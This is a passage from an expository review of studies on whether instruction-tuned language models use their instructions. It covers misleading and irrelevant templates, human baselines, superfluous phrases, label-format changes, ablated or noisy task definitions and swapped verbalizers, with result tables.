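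The labelled examples complicate these results. Sixteen sentence pairs with their answers show what "yes" stands for, so a model could learn the task from them whatever the template says. Tests without examples avoid this problem, but only the T0 models scored well above chance in them. Averaged over the templates of each kind, their accuracies were:

| Model, no examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading |
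|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (3 billion) | 65.7% | 60.5% | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| T0 (11 billion) | 75.7% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| T0++ | 82.4% | 57.7% | 73.1% | 63.5% |

The smallest T0 model hardly distinguished a correct instruction from a misleading one. T0++ did, but its scores varied widely between templates, which the averages don't show. It scored at chance with three of the five irrelevant sentences, including the one about zoning, but 72.2% with a complaint about the inflections of Middle English. When the template asked whether the text was French, it scored 48.4%. The correct answer to that question is always "no", and a model that always gave it would score 47.3%, so T0++ may have been following the instruction here.

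T0++ clearly did not follow the question "Is this grammatically correct?" All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so correctly answering "yes" every time would match the inference labels 52.7% of the time. T0++ matched them 77.6% of the time. Webson and Pavlick point out that it did no better with the instructive template "Are we justified in saying that" (77.3%). But that was its lowest score on any of the ten instructive templates, and the highest was 86.6%.

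### The argument from human readers

Webson and Pavlick interpret these results by assuming that a person who understands instructions will do better with a correct instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant remark or nothing at all. If a model does equally well with a correct and a wrong instruction, it probably doesn't understand the correct one as a person would. Their argument needs only a few misleading prompts to produce high scores.

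They also consider two other explanations. A model might understand the instruction but be unable to do the task, and then it would do badly with every template. This may explain why the models without instruction tuning scored near chance when they had no examples, but it cannot explain scores of 80%. Or a model might ignore the template completely, but then the empty and misleading templates should have done as well as the others, and in general they did not.

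The answer words had a larger effect than the templates. T0 with 3 billion parameters learned much faster when it was asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it was asked a proper inference question and had to answer "cat" or "dog". Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 points after 32 examples. This is what one would expect if the models work out the task partly from the permitted answers.

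### The same prompts given to people

The argument assumes something about people that the 2021 study did not test. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They used 22 of the templates, lightly edited for readability, and kept 504 of the 597 responses after removing people who had answered implausibly fast. They counted only each person's first item, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. T0++, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same 194 items. Unlike T0++, Flan-T5 had seen inference tasks in training.

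When the template was irrelevant, people usually did the inference task anyway. With the complaint about Middle English, 79% of their answers matched the inference label. The models scored similarly, with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. People's scores varied less across the irrelevant templates than the models' scores. The 2021 assumption was therefore wrong about irrelevant prompts, and a model's good score with an irrelevant prompt is not evidence that it interprets prompts differently from a person.

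For the misleading templates, Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task have opposite answers. In one pair, the premise explains that male rabbits are called bucks and female rabbits are called does, and the next sentence says that a female rabbit is a buck. The template asks whether the premise shares many words with that sentence. The correct answer is "yes", even though the answer to the inference task is "no".

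People generally did the task that the template stated. On the template that asked whether two passages had the same meaning, none of their answers matched the inference label, while T0++ and GPT-4 matched it on all five items and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 on three each. Over all ten misleading templates, T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference whatever the question. GPT-4 behaved more like the human participants, though its scores varied widely between templates.

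Each template has only five items, and answers to the same-meaning question are hard to interpret. The second sentence in those items follows from the first but misses its main point, so a model that answers "yes" may be using too loose a standard for sameness of meaning rather than doing inference. The human results are clearer because each person also answered two control questions that tested one of the misleading tasks. The 238 people who got both right matched the inference labels much less often on the misleading test items than the whole group did. The low human scores therefore come from people following the instruction, not from an inability to do inference.

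### Reading or guessing

An irrelevant prompt cannot show whether a model reads instructions, because it contains none. Given such a prompt, a careful reader sees two related sentences, the second often in quotation marks and followed by a question mark, and guesses that the task is to decide whether one supports the other. A model that never reads instructions could make the same guess from the same clues, so both get the same score, which measures how well they infer the task from the input.

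A misleading prompt contains an instruction, so it can distinguish a model that follows the instruction from one that guesses the task from the data, but only on items where the two tasks have different answers. On ordinary RTE data, a model that judged grammar as instructed would still match the inference label on about half the items. The 2023 study comes close to testing instruction use directly because its items have opposite answers for the two tasks. A model that performs the stated task perfectly scores 0% on inference, while one that performs inference perfectly scores 100%.

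Labelled examples make it harder to tell whether a model is following the instruction or relying on cues in the data. In a pilot experiment, Webson and colleagues gave undergraduates 32 items in a row under a single template. One student received the paraphrase question, but the feedback after each answer followed the inference labels. The student soon worked out the real task, and explained afterwards that a good answer did not need to cover all the details. Another student had the same question but no feedback, and kept judging paraphrases. Of two students given the grammar question with inference feedback, one worked out the real task and the other stayed confused. Only one or two people saw each template, but the pilot shows that someone who understands an instruction may abandon it when the labels contradict it. The 2021 results obtained with examples are therefore weaker evidence that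 models don't read their instructions, though the results without examples are less affected.

### Added words that should make no difference

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its answers when the wording changes but the task does not. The irrelevant templates in the 2021 study had quotation marks around the hypothesis and a question mark after it. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, the accuracy of ALBERT and the smaller T0 model dropped substantially. Removing them from instructive templates did not significantly change either model's accuracy.

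Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, studied this kind of sensitivity in three models tuned on FLAN templates. They added a phrase to the instruction, as in "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". A person would answer the question the same way with or without the phrase. They created 80 versions of the phrase by combining ten adjectives, such as "unrelated" and "irrelevant", with eight nouns that replaced "text" and are typical of FLAN templates, such as "questions", "summaries" and "hypotheses".

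To choose the nouns, they scored each word in the templates, giving high scores to words that are frequent in the templates for a few tasks and rare in the rest. If a model has learned to connect such a word with a particular task or answer format, the word might trigger that format even in a request to avoid something.

They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and on BBH, a set of 23 difficult tasks with several answer formats. The scores with an added phrase are averages over the eight nouns, with "unrelated" as the adjective:

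| Model | MMLU, plain | MMLU, phrase added | BBH, plain | BBH, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion) | 47.1% | 45.8% | 33.7% | 26.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion) | 52.5% | 45.8% | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) | 53.1% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 14.7% |

The largest model, FLAN-UL2, lost the most. When the phrase contained the word "questions", its MMLU score fell by 35.1 points to 18.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Suzuki and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one, so the low score suggests that many answers were no longer in the required format. The word "answers", which fits the task, changed the score by only 1.2 points.

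Part of the loss came from the phrase itself, not from the nouns typical of certain tasks. With the neutral noun "text" and varying adjectives, FLAN-UL2 still lost 13.5 points on BBH. As a control, Suzuki and colleagues tried seven nouns with low scores, such as "messages" and "opinions". FLAN-UL2 lost between four and five points on MMLU with these nouns and almost 20 with the typical ones. For FLAN-T5 XXL, the two sets of nouns lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts. The evidence that typical nouns are especially harmful therefore comes mainly from FLAN-UL2.

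In one BBH task, a single word may have set the answer format. The task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and the model should answer "yes" or "no", but FLAN-T5 XXL often gave answers such as "(II)". In the FLAN templates, "plausible" appears in a multiple-choice task about causes and effects, so the word may have triggered a multiple-choice answer. The superfluous phrase helped in this task because it made "yes" and "no" answers more common.

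### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, changed the labels of multiple-choice options. They asked 20 instruction-tuned models with open weights to pick the right option and to respond with only its label. The labels were letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals, and the questions and options stayed the same. A model that knows the answer should do equally well with all three. The table gives accuracy on MMLU:

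| Labels | Average of 20 models | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2% | 47.5% | 79.9% |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6% | 8.4% | 78.7% |

The gap between the best and worst label style was more than 30 points for ten models and less than 8 for eight. Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 2 32B both had gaps of no more than 1.2 points. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the gap was 5.2 points for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and 72.2 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

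Lim and Lim also required an exact match, so a model that chose the right option but gave the wrong kind of label scored nothing. They checked how often this might have happened on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test with ten options per question. When asked for letters, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid one only 15.0% of the time. Counting numbers as valid raises the share to 91.0%, so about three quarters of its answers were numbers. The lower scores therefore do not show that the model knew less. Some of the MMLU-Pro results should be treated with caution because the paper's tables disagree. For Llama 3.3 70B with Roman numerals, they give an accuracy of 53.1% but a valid label in only 16.5% of answers.

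Lim and Lim describe the three versions as having the same meaning. The questions do, but the instructions differ, because "Respond with only the letter" and "Respond with only the number" require different outputs. A model that answers "2" to both has ignored part of the instruction. So this experiment also provides evidence about whether models follow instructions, at least for the format of the answer.

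Some of that evidence clearly shows models using the instruction to produce the required answer. When Lim and Lim removed the instruction but left the labelled options in place, Qwen2.5 7B fell by 41.6 points from its score of 67.9% with Roman numerals, and OLMo 2 32B fell by 34.0 points. Across the models in this test, the average loss on MMLU was 10.8 points with Roman numerals and 1.9 with ordinary numbers.

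Three demonstrations with the right labels produced no significant improvement on average, though they greatly helped some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 26.6 points on MMLU-Pro with letters. In another test, Lim and Lim left the options blank and expected the models to guess. Accuracy was close to chance with numbers and well below it with letters and Roman numerals. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that sensibly pointed out the missing options would also score zero.

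### Both failures in one model

Each of these failures could have a harmless explanation, but the two explanations conflict when both failures occur in the same model. A model that does well despite a wrong instruction might be making a reasonable guess about what the user meant, as people do with irrelevant prompts, but then it should also ignore a superfluous phrase. A model that reacts to small changes in wording might be reading very closely, but then it should notice that the wrong instruction asks about paraphrase.

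The human comparison and the superfluous-instruction study both tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model. It tended to do inference even when the template specified a different task, and it lost 6.7 points on MMLU and 9.9 on BBH when a phrase that didn't change the task was added. The best explanation is that its answers depend on the prompt, but partly through words and formats associated with familiar tasks. The smaller T0 model behaved similarly, in that its results differed little between correct and misleading templates but changed substantially with punctuation.

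Instructions do still affect these models. When T0++ had no examples, it did much better with correct instructions than with misleading ones. The evidence for both failures together comes from T0 and Flan-T5, models from 2021 and 2022. Lim and Lim tested open models from 2023 to 2025, but their experiment did not include misleading tasks, and several of those models handled the changed labels well. The most recent proprietary model in the four studies is the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It followed misleading instructions more often than the older models did, but none of the studies tested it with superfluous phrases or changed labels.

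## Training with the instruction cut down or scrambled

A misleading prompt tests a model after instruction tuning. Another way to find out what the tuning teaches is to train one model on instructions that have been cut down or scrambled and another on the originals, then compare them. If the two score the same, the training did not depend on what was removed. In 2023, two groups did this with Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection with long task definitions, and both found that the models could do without much of the text.

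### Definitions reduced to their labels

Kung and Peng trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 held-out English tasks from the same collection. They compared the full original task definitions with two reduced versions. The simplified version kept only the permitted answers, so it was blank for tasks that call for free text. The empty version was blank for every task. Each model received the same kind of definition in training and in testing.

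In one task, the full definition describes a short story with a beginning, two possible middles and an ending. Under this definition, the model must choose the middle that makes the story incoherent, or the less sensible one if both are plausible. The simplified version is "Label: 1. Label: 2.", so a reader can't tell whether to choose the better or worse middle.

Models trained with simplified definitions nevertheless did almost as well as models trained with full ones, whether the training set had 10 examples per task or 800. The result held for exact matches on classification tasks and for ROUGE-L, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap, on generation tasks. Kung and Peng concluded that the models may use only the information about permitted outputs. They got a similar result with T0's data and its 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 60.69 with simplified prompts and 61.93 with the originals.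 T0's prompts ordinarily contain no demonstrations, so the model in that test probably had only the input and the labels to use.

Full definitions did score slightly higher on word overlap in classification tasks, and one task shows how this can happen. The model must work out what a marked number refers to, such as a year, an age or an object mentioned elsewhere in the text. For an object, the answer is "REFERENCE" plus the object's name, and 94% of the test answers are of this type. Neither model got any of these exactly right, but the one with the full definition predicted "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, compared with 4% for the one with the simplified definition. Kung and Peng suspect that this is because the word occurs eight times in the full definition. But the model may have been following a rule in the full definition, missing from the simplified one, to prefer "REFERENCE" whenever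 two answers are possible.

### Wrong answers in the demonstrations

In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions and corrupted the demonstrations. They trained models with "delusive" demonstrations, which were negative examples from Super-NaturalInstructions whose answers have the right form but are wrong. They then tested the models with correct demonstrations. With up to 50 training examples per task, these models did almost as well as models trained with correct demonstrations. With 200, the model trained with correct demonstrations did slightly better.

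Delusive demonstrations did more damage in the test prompt than in training. They lowered the scores of all the models, including the one trained with only delusive demonstrations. The largest drops were mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle" and a wrong demonstration obscures the relation. The models were therefore using the link between question and answer in the demonstrations, although correct demonstrations had made little difference to their training. Definitions could likewise add little to training and still affect what the trained model does.

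### What a guesser would score

To find out how much of the benefit of tuning comes from the answer format, Kung and Peng added a baseline that picks at random from each classification task's possible labels. It gets 42.6% of the answers right, because most of these tasks have only a few labels. The untuned T5 model gets 12.78%. After tuning on a single example from each training task, T5 reaches 43%, about the same as the random baseline.

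Tuning on one example per task raised the share of answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Dividing the correct answers by the permitted ones puts the share of permitted answers that were correct at about 47% before tuning and about 44% afterwards. This comparison is rough, since the untuned model may have given permitted answers mainly on easier tasks, but it gives no sign that the tuning made the model better at choosing between labels. More training did help, and with 200 examples per task the model reached 52%, more than nine points above guessing.

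The baseline is slightly unfair to the model because the experimenters give the guesser the labels, while the model has to find them in the prompt for a task it has never trained on. The model gives a permitted answer 97% of the time, so it makes limited use of the prompt, though it can do this without identifying the task.

The same problem can distort comparisons between models. Wang and colleagues had found T0 hardly better than an untuned T5 model on their collection, with 32.3 points to 30.2, and suspected that its training prompts were too different in style. Kung and Peng tested T0 again with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing anything except a permitted label. They compared it with Tk-Instruct, here their 770-million-parameter T5 model with 10 training examples per task:

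| Model | Permitted labels | Correct on classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.65% |
| T0 | 64.61% | 34.03% |
| T0, constrained | 100% | 51.31% |
| Tk-Instruct | 96.23% | 44.29% |
| Tk-Instruct, constrained | 100% | 47.12% |

Without the constraint, T0 does worse than guessing and scores ten points below Tk-Instruct, largely because it gives answers in the wrong form. With the constraint, it scores four points above Tk-Instruct, so an evaluation that ignored answer format would have reversed their ranking on these tasks. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) found that answer format also matters when the instructions are intact. On average, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with an instruction from its training data that described the wrong task but the right answer format than with a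 correct instruction it had not seen.

### Eight kinds of content

A simplified definition loses everything except the labels at once. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, removed one kind of content at a time. Three of them sorted the text of all 876 English definitions in the collection into eight types:

- the main description of the input
- further details about the input
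- the action to perform
- mentions of the input within that action
- the main description of the output
- further details about the output
- the list of labels
- explanations of what the labels mean

They then retrained models without particular types and tested them on 76 tasks that they had withheld from training. Every prompt also contained two demonstrations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs:

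| Definition in training and testing | Text kept | All tasks | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 53.63 | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| No further details | 56% | 52.16 | 66.70 | 40.60 |
| No description of the input | 67% | 51.61 | 64.94 | 41.92 |
| No explanations of labels | 89% | 47.25 | 61.28 | 37.04 |
| No list of labels | 92% | 46.34 | 60.45 | 36.09 |
| No label information at all | 80% | 43.85 | 55.30 | 35.53 |
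| Full, words shuffled | 100% | 48.57 | 64.10 | 37.26 |
| Metadata only | – | 53.21 | 73.43 | 39.24 |
| No definition | 0% | 44.26 | 55.64 | 35.99 |

The further details make up 44% of the definition text, but removing them lowered performance by only 1.5 points. Label information makes up a fifth of the text. When it was removed, the model did no better than with the two demonstrations and no definition at all, even though the remaining text included the sentence about what to do.

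Removing label information also lowered scores on generation tasks by 5.6 points, which is hard to explain because these tasks have no labels. Yin and colleagues leave the cause open. A model may learn to use definitions mostly from classification tasks, where the labels make them useful, and then do the same on generation tasks. If so, removing the labels would make the model use definitions less on both kinds of task.

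The metadata version replaces the definition with a form that lists the task's category, type of reasoning, domain and labels. Scores were almost as high as with the full definition, and higher on classification. This suggests that the model does not need complete sentences. But a category such as "spam classification" is itself a short instruction, so this result is weaker evidence against instruction use than the results for bare labels.

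Shuffling the words removed a little more than half of the benefit of a definition. A model that merely picked out label words should not need them in order, so this suggests that the 3-billion-parameter model used some of the sentence structure. But shuffling also breaks up labels of more than one word, such as "Text one", which may explain some of the loss.

### Familiar labels and new ones

Yin and colleagues also split the classification tasks by whether the same set of labels had appeared in the training tasks. The table shows how the score changed when they removed each kind of label information:

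| Labels | List removed | Explanations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +0.12 | −13.21 |
| Not seen in training | −15.85 | −6.09 |

The effect of removing the list of labels is consistent with the models learning answer formats. A model that has often answered "Yes" or "No" can do without a list of those labels, but it needs one when the labels are new.

The effect of removing the explanations is harder to attribute to format. In one task in the collection, "Yes" means that a verb is a negation, while in another it means that one event could plausibly be a reason to want another. The explanation specifies which meaning applies, and without it the score on familiar labels fell by 13 points, even though two demonstrations remained in the prompt. The models could evidently use the label meanings given in the definition. This is the study's best evidence that models use instructions.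 Kung and Peng removed the same kind of text with little loss, but their smaller model may have been less able to use it.

### Shorter and more regular definitions

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained models on full definitions and shortened the definitions only after training. Their algorithm divides each sentence into grammatical phrases, from the largest down to single words, and tries removing each one. It leaves a phrase out if the model's score on 100 examples of the task does not fall. They then measured the effect of the shortening on 100 other examples of the same task.

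An algorithm shortened the definitions given to each model. It kept 41% of the text for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 50.3 to 53.1, and 34% for the smaller T5 model, which gained 1.6 points. The algorithm preserved 80% of the label explanations but only about half of the text on the action to perform. Sometimes part of the label list was enough. The algorithm often deleted the main verb, and many of the shortened definitions are ungrammatical fragments.

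Deleting the other 59% of the text raised the score by almost three points, so the model had not ignored it; some of the deleted phrases must have been making its answers worse. The result shows that a shorter text can work better for a particular model, but not that the model could have found the important parts unaided, because the algorithm needs 100 solved examples of each task to decide what to cut.

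Many people had contributed definitions, and Yin and colleagues suspected that inconsistent writing made the key information hard to find. To fix this, they first rewrote every definition as a form with three fields. For a task about reviews, the input field contains "a review about a place", the action field contains the instruction to give a rating from "1 star" to "5 stars", and the output field contains the rating.

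Their second remedy was an additional training stage before instruction tuning, which they call meta-tuning. The model receives two demonstrations and the name of a field, and has to write the contents of that field. These are the scores on the official test tasks:

| Model | Full definition | Three fields | Three fields and meta-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 40.70 | 43.76 | 44.89 |
| T5, 770 million | 47.50 | 50.84 | 51.46 |
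| T5, 3 billion | 54.08 | 55.58 | 56.12 |

Most of the gain comes from the new format, and the largest model gains the least, perhaps because it was already better at finding the key information in ordinary prose. Meta-tuning, which trains the model to work out the instruction from the demonstrations, adds between half a point and just over one point. That gain could come from the model inferring the task better rather than reading the definition more closely.

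### Two demonstrations in every prompt

In both groups' main experiments, the prompts still contained two demonstrations when the definition was missing. From two solved examples of the story task, a person can work out that the label marks the worse middle. The demonstrations leave little uncertainty about the task, so by the limit derived earlier, the definition can add little, even for a perfect reader.

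Wang and colleagues had already collected the data for testing this explanation. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on different kinds of prompts and tested each on the same kind:

| Demonstrations | Without definition | With definition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 45.0 | 23.8 |
| One | 43.9 | 52.4 | 8.5 |
| Two | 49.3 | 54.3 | 5.0 |
| Four | 49.8 | 53.5 | 3.7 |

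With no demonstrations and no definition, the prompt gave only the name of the dataset and the task category. Adding the definition to this prompt raised the score by almost 24 points. The gain shrank with each increase in the number of demonstrations, as one would expect if demonstrations and the definition supply much of the same information. Not all of the initial gain reflects an understanding of the task, because without demonstrations the definition is also the main source for the labels and the format.

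Wang and colleagues also tested these models on kinds of prompts that they had not trained on. When given only a definition, the model trained with a definition and two demonstrations scored 42.1, while the model trained with two demonstrations and no definition scored 22.4. If the first model had learned to ignore definitions because the demonstrations were enough, it should have done about as badly as the second. It had therefore learned something from the definitions, even though they added only five points in its own training format. This is strong evidence that a model can use its instructions even when retraining without them causes only a small loss.

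Demonstrations can also hide the effect of damaging the definition after training. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, shuffled the words of the definitions in the test prompts of T5 models that had trained on intact ones. Accuracy on inference tasks fell from 40.1% to 8.6% without demonstrations, but only from 46.6% to 41.5% with two. When they substituted the definition of a randomly chosen task, accuracy was 1.2% without demonstrations and 28.3% with them. A model that recognised the inference task from the sentence pairs and answered as usual would have scored far above 1.2%, so the definition must have determined at least the kind of answer the models gave.

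### Larger models and Alpaca

Model size also limits what the ablations can show. In the study by Yin and colleagues, removing the definition lowered the score of BART-Large, which has about 400 million parameters, by 1.5 points. It lowered the score of the 770-million-parameter T5 by 4.0 points and that of the 3-billion-parameter T5 by 9.4. BART-Large's score had little room to fall, since even with full definitions it was only about a point above that of a program that picks random labels and copies inputs. These results are a reason not to apply findings from the smallest models to much larger ones, though three models of two designs are too few to establish a trend.

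Kung and Peng later tested two models with 7 billion parameters, the base model LLaMA and Alpaca, a chat-style model made from it. When they simplified the definitions only at test time and gave Alpaca one demonstration, its score on generation tasks fell 9.6 points, from 44.4 to 34.8. Its score on classification tasks, where the simplified definitions kept the labels, fell 3.4 points. They also trained Alpaca further on Super-NaturalInstructions, once with full definitions and once with simplified ones. The two versions differed by only 3.0 points on generation tasks, and the difference was about the same for LLaMA.

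After retraining, the model had learned to get the task from the demonstration and the input, so the 3.0-point difference is what it still lost by not having the definition. The 9.6-point difference is a better guide to how much the original Alpaca relied on definitions, although some of that loss may have occurred because prompts without instructions were unfamiliar to it. Kung and Peng conclude that Alpaca needs a well-written definition for generation tasks.

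### Training on noisy instructions

If a model can learn from simplified definitions, it may also be able to learn from instructions with errors in them. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tried this as a way to prepare models for careless users. They had six ways of damaging an instruction:

- deleting its stop words, such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling a quarter of the words
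- deleting a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter with words that another language model predicted
- inserting words that this model predicted
- misspelling a quarter of the words

The input and the response stayed intact.

They fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on almost 123,000 examples from three collections, damaging none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions. The table compares the models trained with none or all of the instructions damaged against the untuned base models, on MMLU and BBH with every test instruction damaged. The MMLU prompts contained five demonstrations, and the BBH prompts contained three with worked reasoning.

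| Model | MMLU: untuned | Clean tuning | Noisy tuning | BBH: untuned | Clean tuning | Noisy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Most of the gains from noisy tuning are smaller than one point and no larger than the variation between test runs. The clearest gain on MMLU is 1.4 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2.5 7B gained 3.2 points on BBH, but only because clean tuning had pushed its score below the base model's, and noisy tuning recovered only part of that loss. With clean test instructions, noisy tuning did not lower MMLU scores, and Llama 3.1 70B gained half a point. However, *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports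 that perturbed training data made programming models more robust but slightly worse on clean tasks.

Alajrami and colleagues also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but those scores are too odd to interpret. Qwen2.5 7B, tuned on undamaged instructions, scored 80.6% when the test instructions were also undamaged, 12.6% when a quarter of them were damaged, and 44.6% when all of them were. The paper does not explain why the score rose with more damage.

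In a smaller experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled the words of every instruction in a single training collection. Llama 3.1 8B tuned on this data gave truthful and informative answers to 61.3% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 60.2% when tuned with intact instructions and 33.5% without tuning. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on word order in the instructions. The responses alone may have produced it, since Hewitt (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that even training only on responses makes a model follow instructions. A shuffled instruction also keeps its words, and a reader can often guess what "paragraph the summarize following" means.

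These results could mean that noisy tuning makes models better at recovering the meaning of a damaged instruction, or that it makes them indifferent to instructions. Misspelling an instruction would not hurt a model that ignored it. Alajrami and colleagues suggest in one place that noise directs the model to the core meaning of the task, and in another that the model may infer the task largely from the input. Their main tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because they damage the instruction but never ask for a different task. Their additional MMLU test without demonstrations has the same limitation, because a question with four lettered options already shows what to do.

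A few sample answers are slight evidence against the model being indifferent to the instruction. One BBH question asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the correct order. After tuning on fully noisy instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly when the instruction had misspellings or lacked stop words, but wrongly when "correct" became "following" or when "sentence" and "order" were missing. This could easily be chance, since there are only four examples with two options each. A better test would keep the two phrases and give the model a misspelled request for something else, such as the number of words in the first phrase.

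## Instructions that conflict with the usual task

The misleading inference templates and the replaced agent tasks kept the input fixed and asked for something that the usual task would not give. Other studies have built such conflicts into ordinary datasets, which gives them far more items. For example, an instruction may ask for the opposite of the sentiment in a clearly positive film review. The right answer is then "negative", but a model that misread the review and ignored the instruction would also answer "negative", so the experimenters also need its answer to the ordinary request.

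### Labels with swapped meanings

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, varied how strongly the instruction conflicts with the usual task. A verbalizer is the rule for which word stands for which class. They changed this rule in the instruction and left the classification itself alone. For film reviews, they used these words:

| Kind of label | For a positive review | For a negative review |
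|---|---|---|
| Natural | "positive", "1" or "yes" | "negative", "0" or "no" |
| Neutral | one of a pair such as "foo" and "bar", or "lake" and "river" | the other word of the pair |
| Unnatural | "negative", "0" or "no" | "positive", "1" or "yes" |

The instruction states the rule, for example by telling the model to output "negative" if the review is positive. Li and colleagues wrote such instructions for nine datasets with two classes each: three on sentiment or emotion, three on inference, two on paraphrase, and one on whether descriptions of films are subjective or objective. They tested each of the twelve rules on 100 examples per dataset. The main experiments included no demonstrations, so a model could learn the rule only from the instruction.

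Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral labels. Small models lost accuracy when the labels were arbitrary words, but GPT-4 and the two strongest GPT-3.5 models lost almost none, so they could follow a rule whose words had nothing to do with the task. With unnatural labels, the effect of size depended on the model family. OPT-IML got worse with size, Flan-T5 got worse and then better, and both stayed well below the 50% expected from guessing. The GPT models improved with size, but GPT-4 still scored 15.7 points lower than with natural labels.

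The hardest rule swapped the names of the classes, such as "positive" and "negative". Averaged over the nine datasets, GPT-4 scored near 50%, about the same as random guessing, because it followed the rule on some datasets and did not follow it on others. On film reviews, the swap lowered its score by only 5 points. On SICK, one of the inference datasets, it lost 99 points, going from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, so it must have given the usual label almost every time.

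Li and colleagues suspected that models apply the swap less well on inference than on sentiment because inference requires more reasoning. When they added the phrase "Let's think step by step", GPT-4 and ChatGPT improved greatly on inference. The phrase had little effect on sentiment, and it lowered ChatGPT's scores on all three sentiment datasets. Both models now did clearly better than guessing overall, but GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than it did with the natural names, and the Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models remained below 50%. The type of task cannot be the whole explanation either, because both GPT models coped with the swap on one paraphrase dataset but only GPT-4 did on the other.

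In a further test with later versions of the two models, four demonstrations that used the swapped names raised GPT-4's score from 58.4% to 88.4%, close to its 91.7% with the natural names. ChatGPT's score rose only from 52.1% to 56.4%. GPT-4 could therefore apply the swap. It may have learned the rule from the demonstrations, or they may only have confirmed that the user was serious about an odd request.

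The results above are for models from 2023 or earlier. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) used the same test in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* to measure how fine-tuning on questions about images affects two Llama chat models. The fine-tuned models scored lower than the originals in nearly every version of the experiment. They tended to follow instructions better if their training requests specified an output format. However, the scores measure word overlap, so the answer "The movie review is positive" gets only 0.4 out of 1 when the required answer is "positive". Some of the decline may therefore come from wordier answers that contain the right label.

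### Simple operations on a known answer

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested requests closer to ordinary use than asking for "negative" to mean positive. It took multiple-choice questions from five datasets and asked models to follow a simple instruction when answering, such as to print the answer's text in capitals or backwards, add one to it if it is a number, or list the incorrect options in order. The models could reason in writing before answering. For comparison, it also asked each model for just the letter of the correct option.

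The table shows the share of exactly correct outputs. The third column averages five groups of operations, and the last column gives the drop in score as a percentage of the score with letters. GPT-4o answered fewer questions than the other models.

| Model | Letter only | With an operation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 24% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 51% | 37.3% |
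| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 38% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 52% | 36.2% |

Murthy and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less than smaller ones of the same family. This is true of the share of correct answers lost, but in points, the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 33 and the largest lost 30. The smallest model lost almost all of its correct answers because it had few to begin with.

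A model that fails here may have ignored the instruction, chosen the wrong option, or carried out the operation badly. To separate these causes, Murthy and colleagues used a program to compare each wrong output with a list of likely mistakes. When the instruction asked for capitals, for example, the right option without capitals counted as an instruction error, and a wrong option in capitals counted as a knowledge error. This method classified about 80% of the errors. The strongest models made few knowledge errors but still made many instruction errors. Even when the instruction was simply to give the text of the right option instead of its letter, scores fell by about 20% on average, partly because some models still gave letters.

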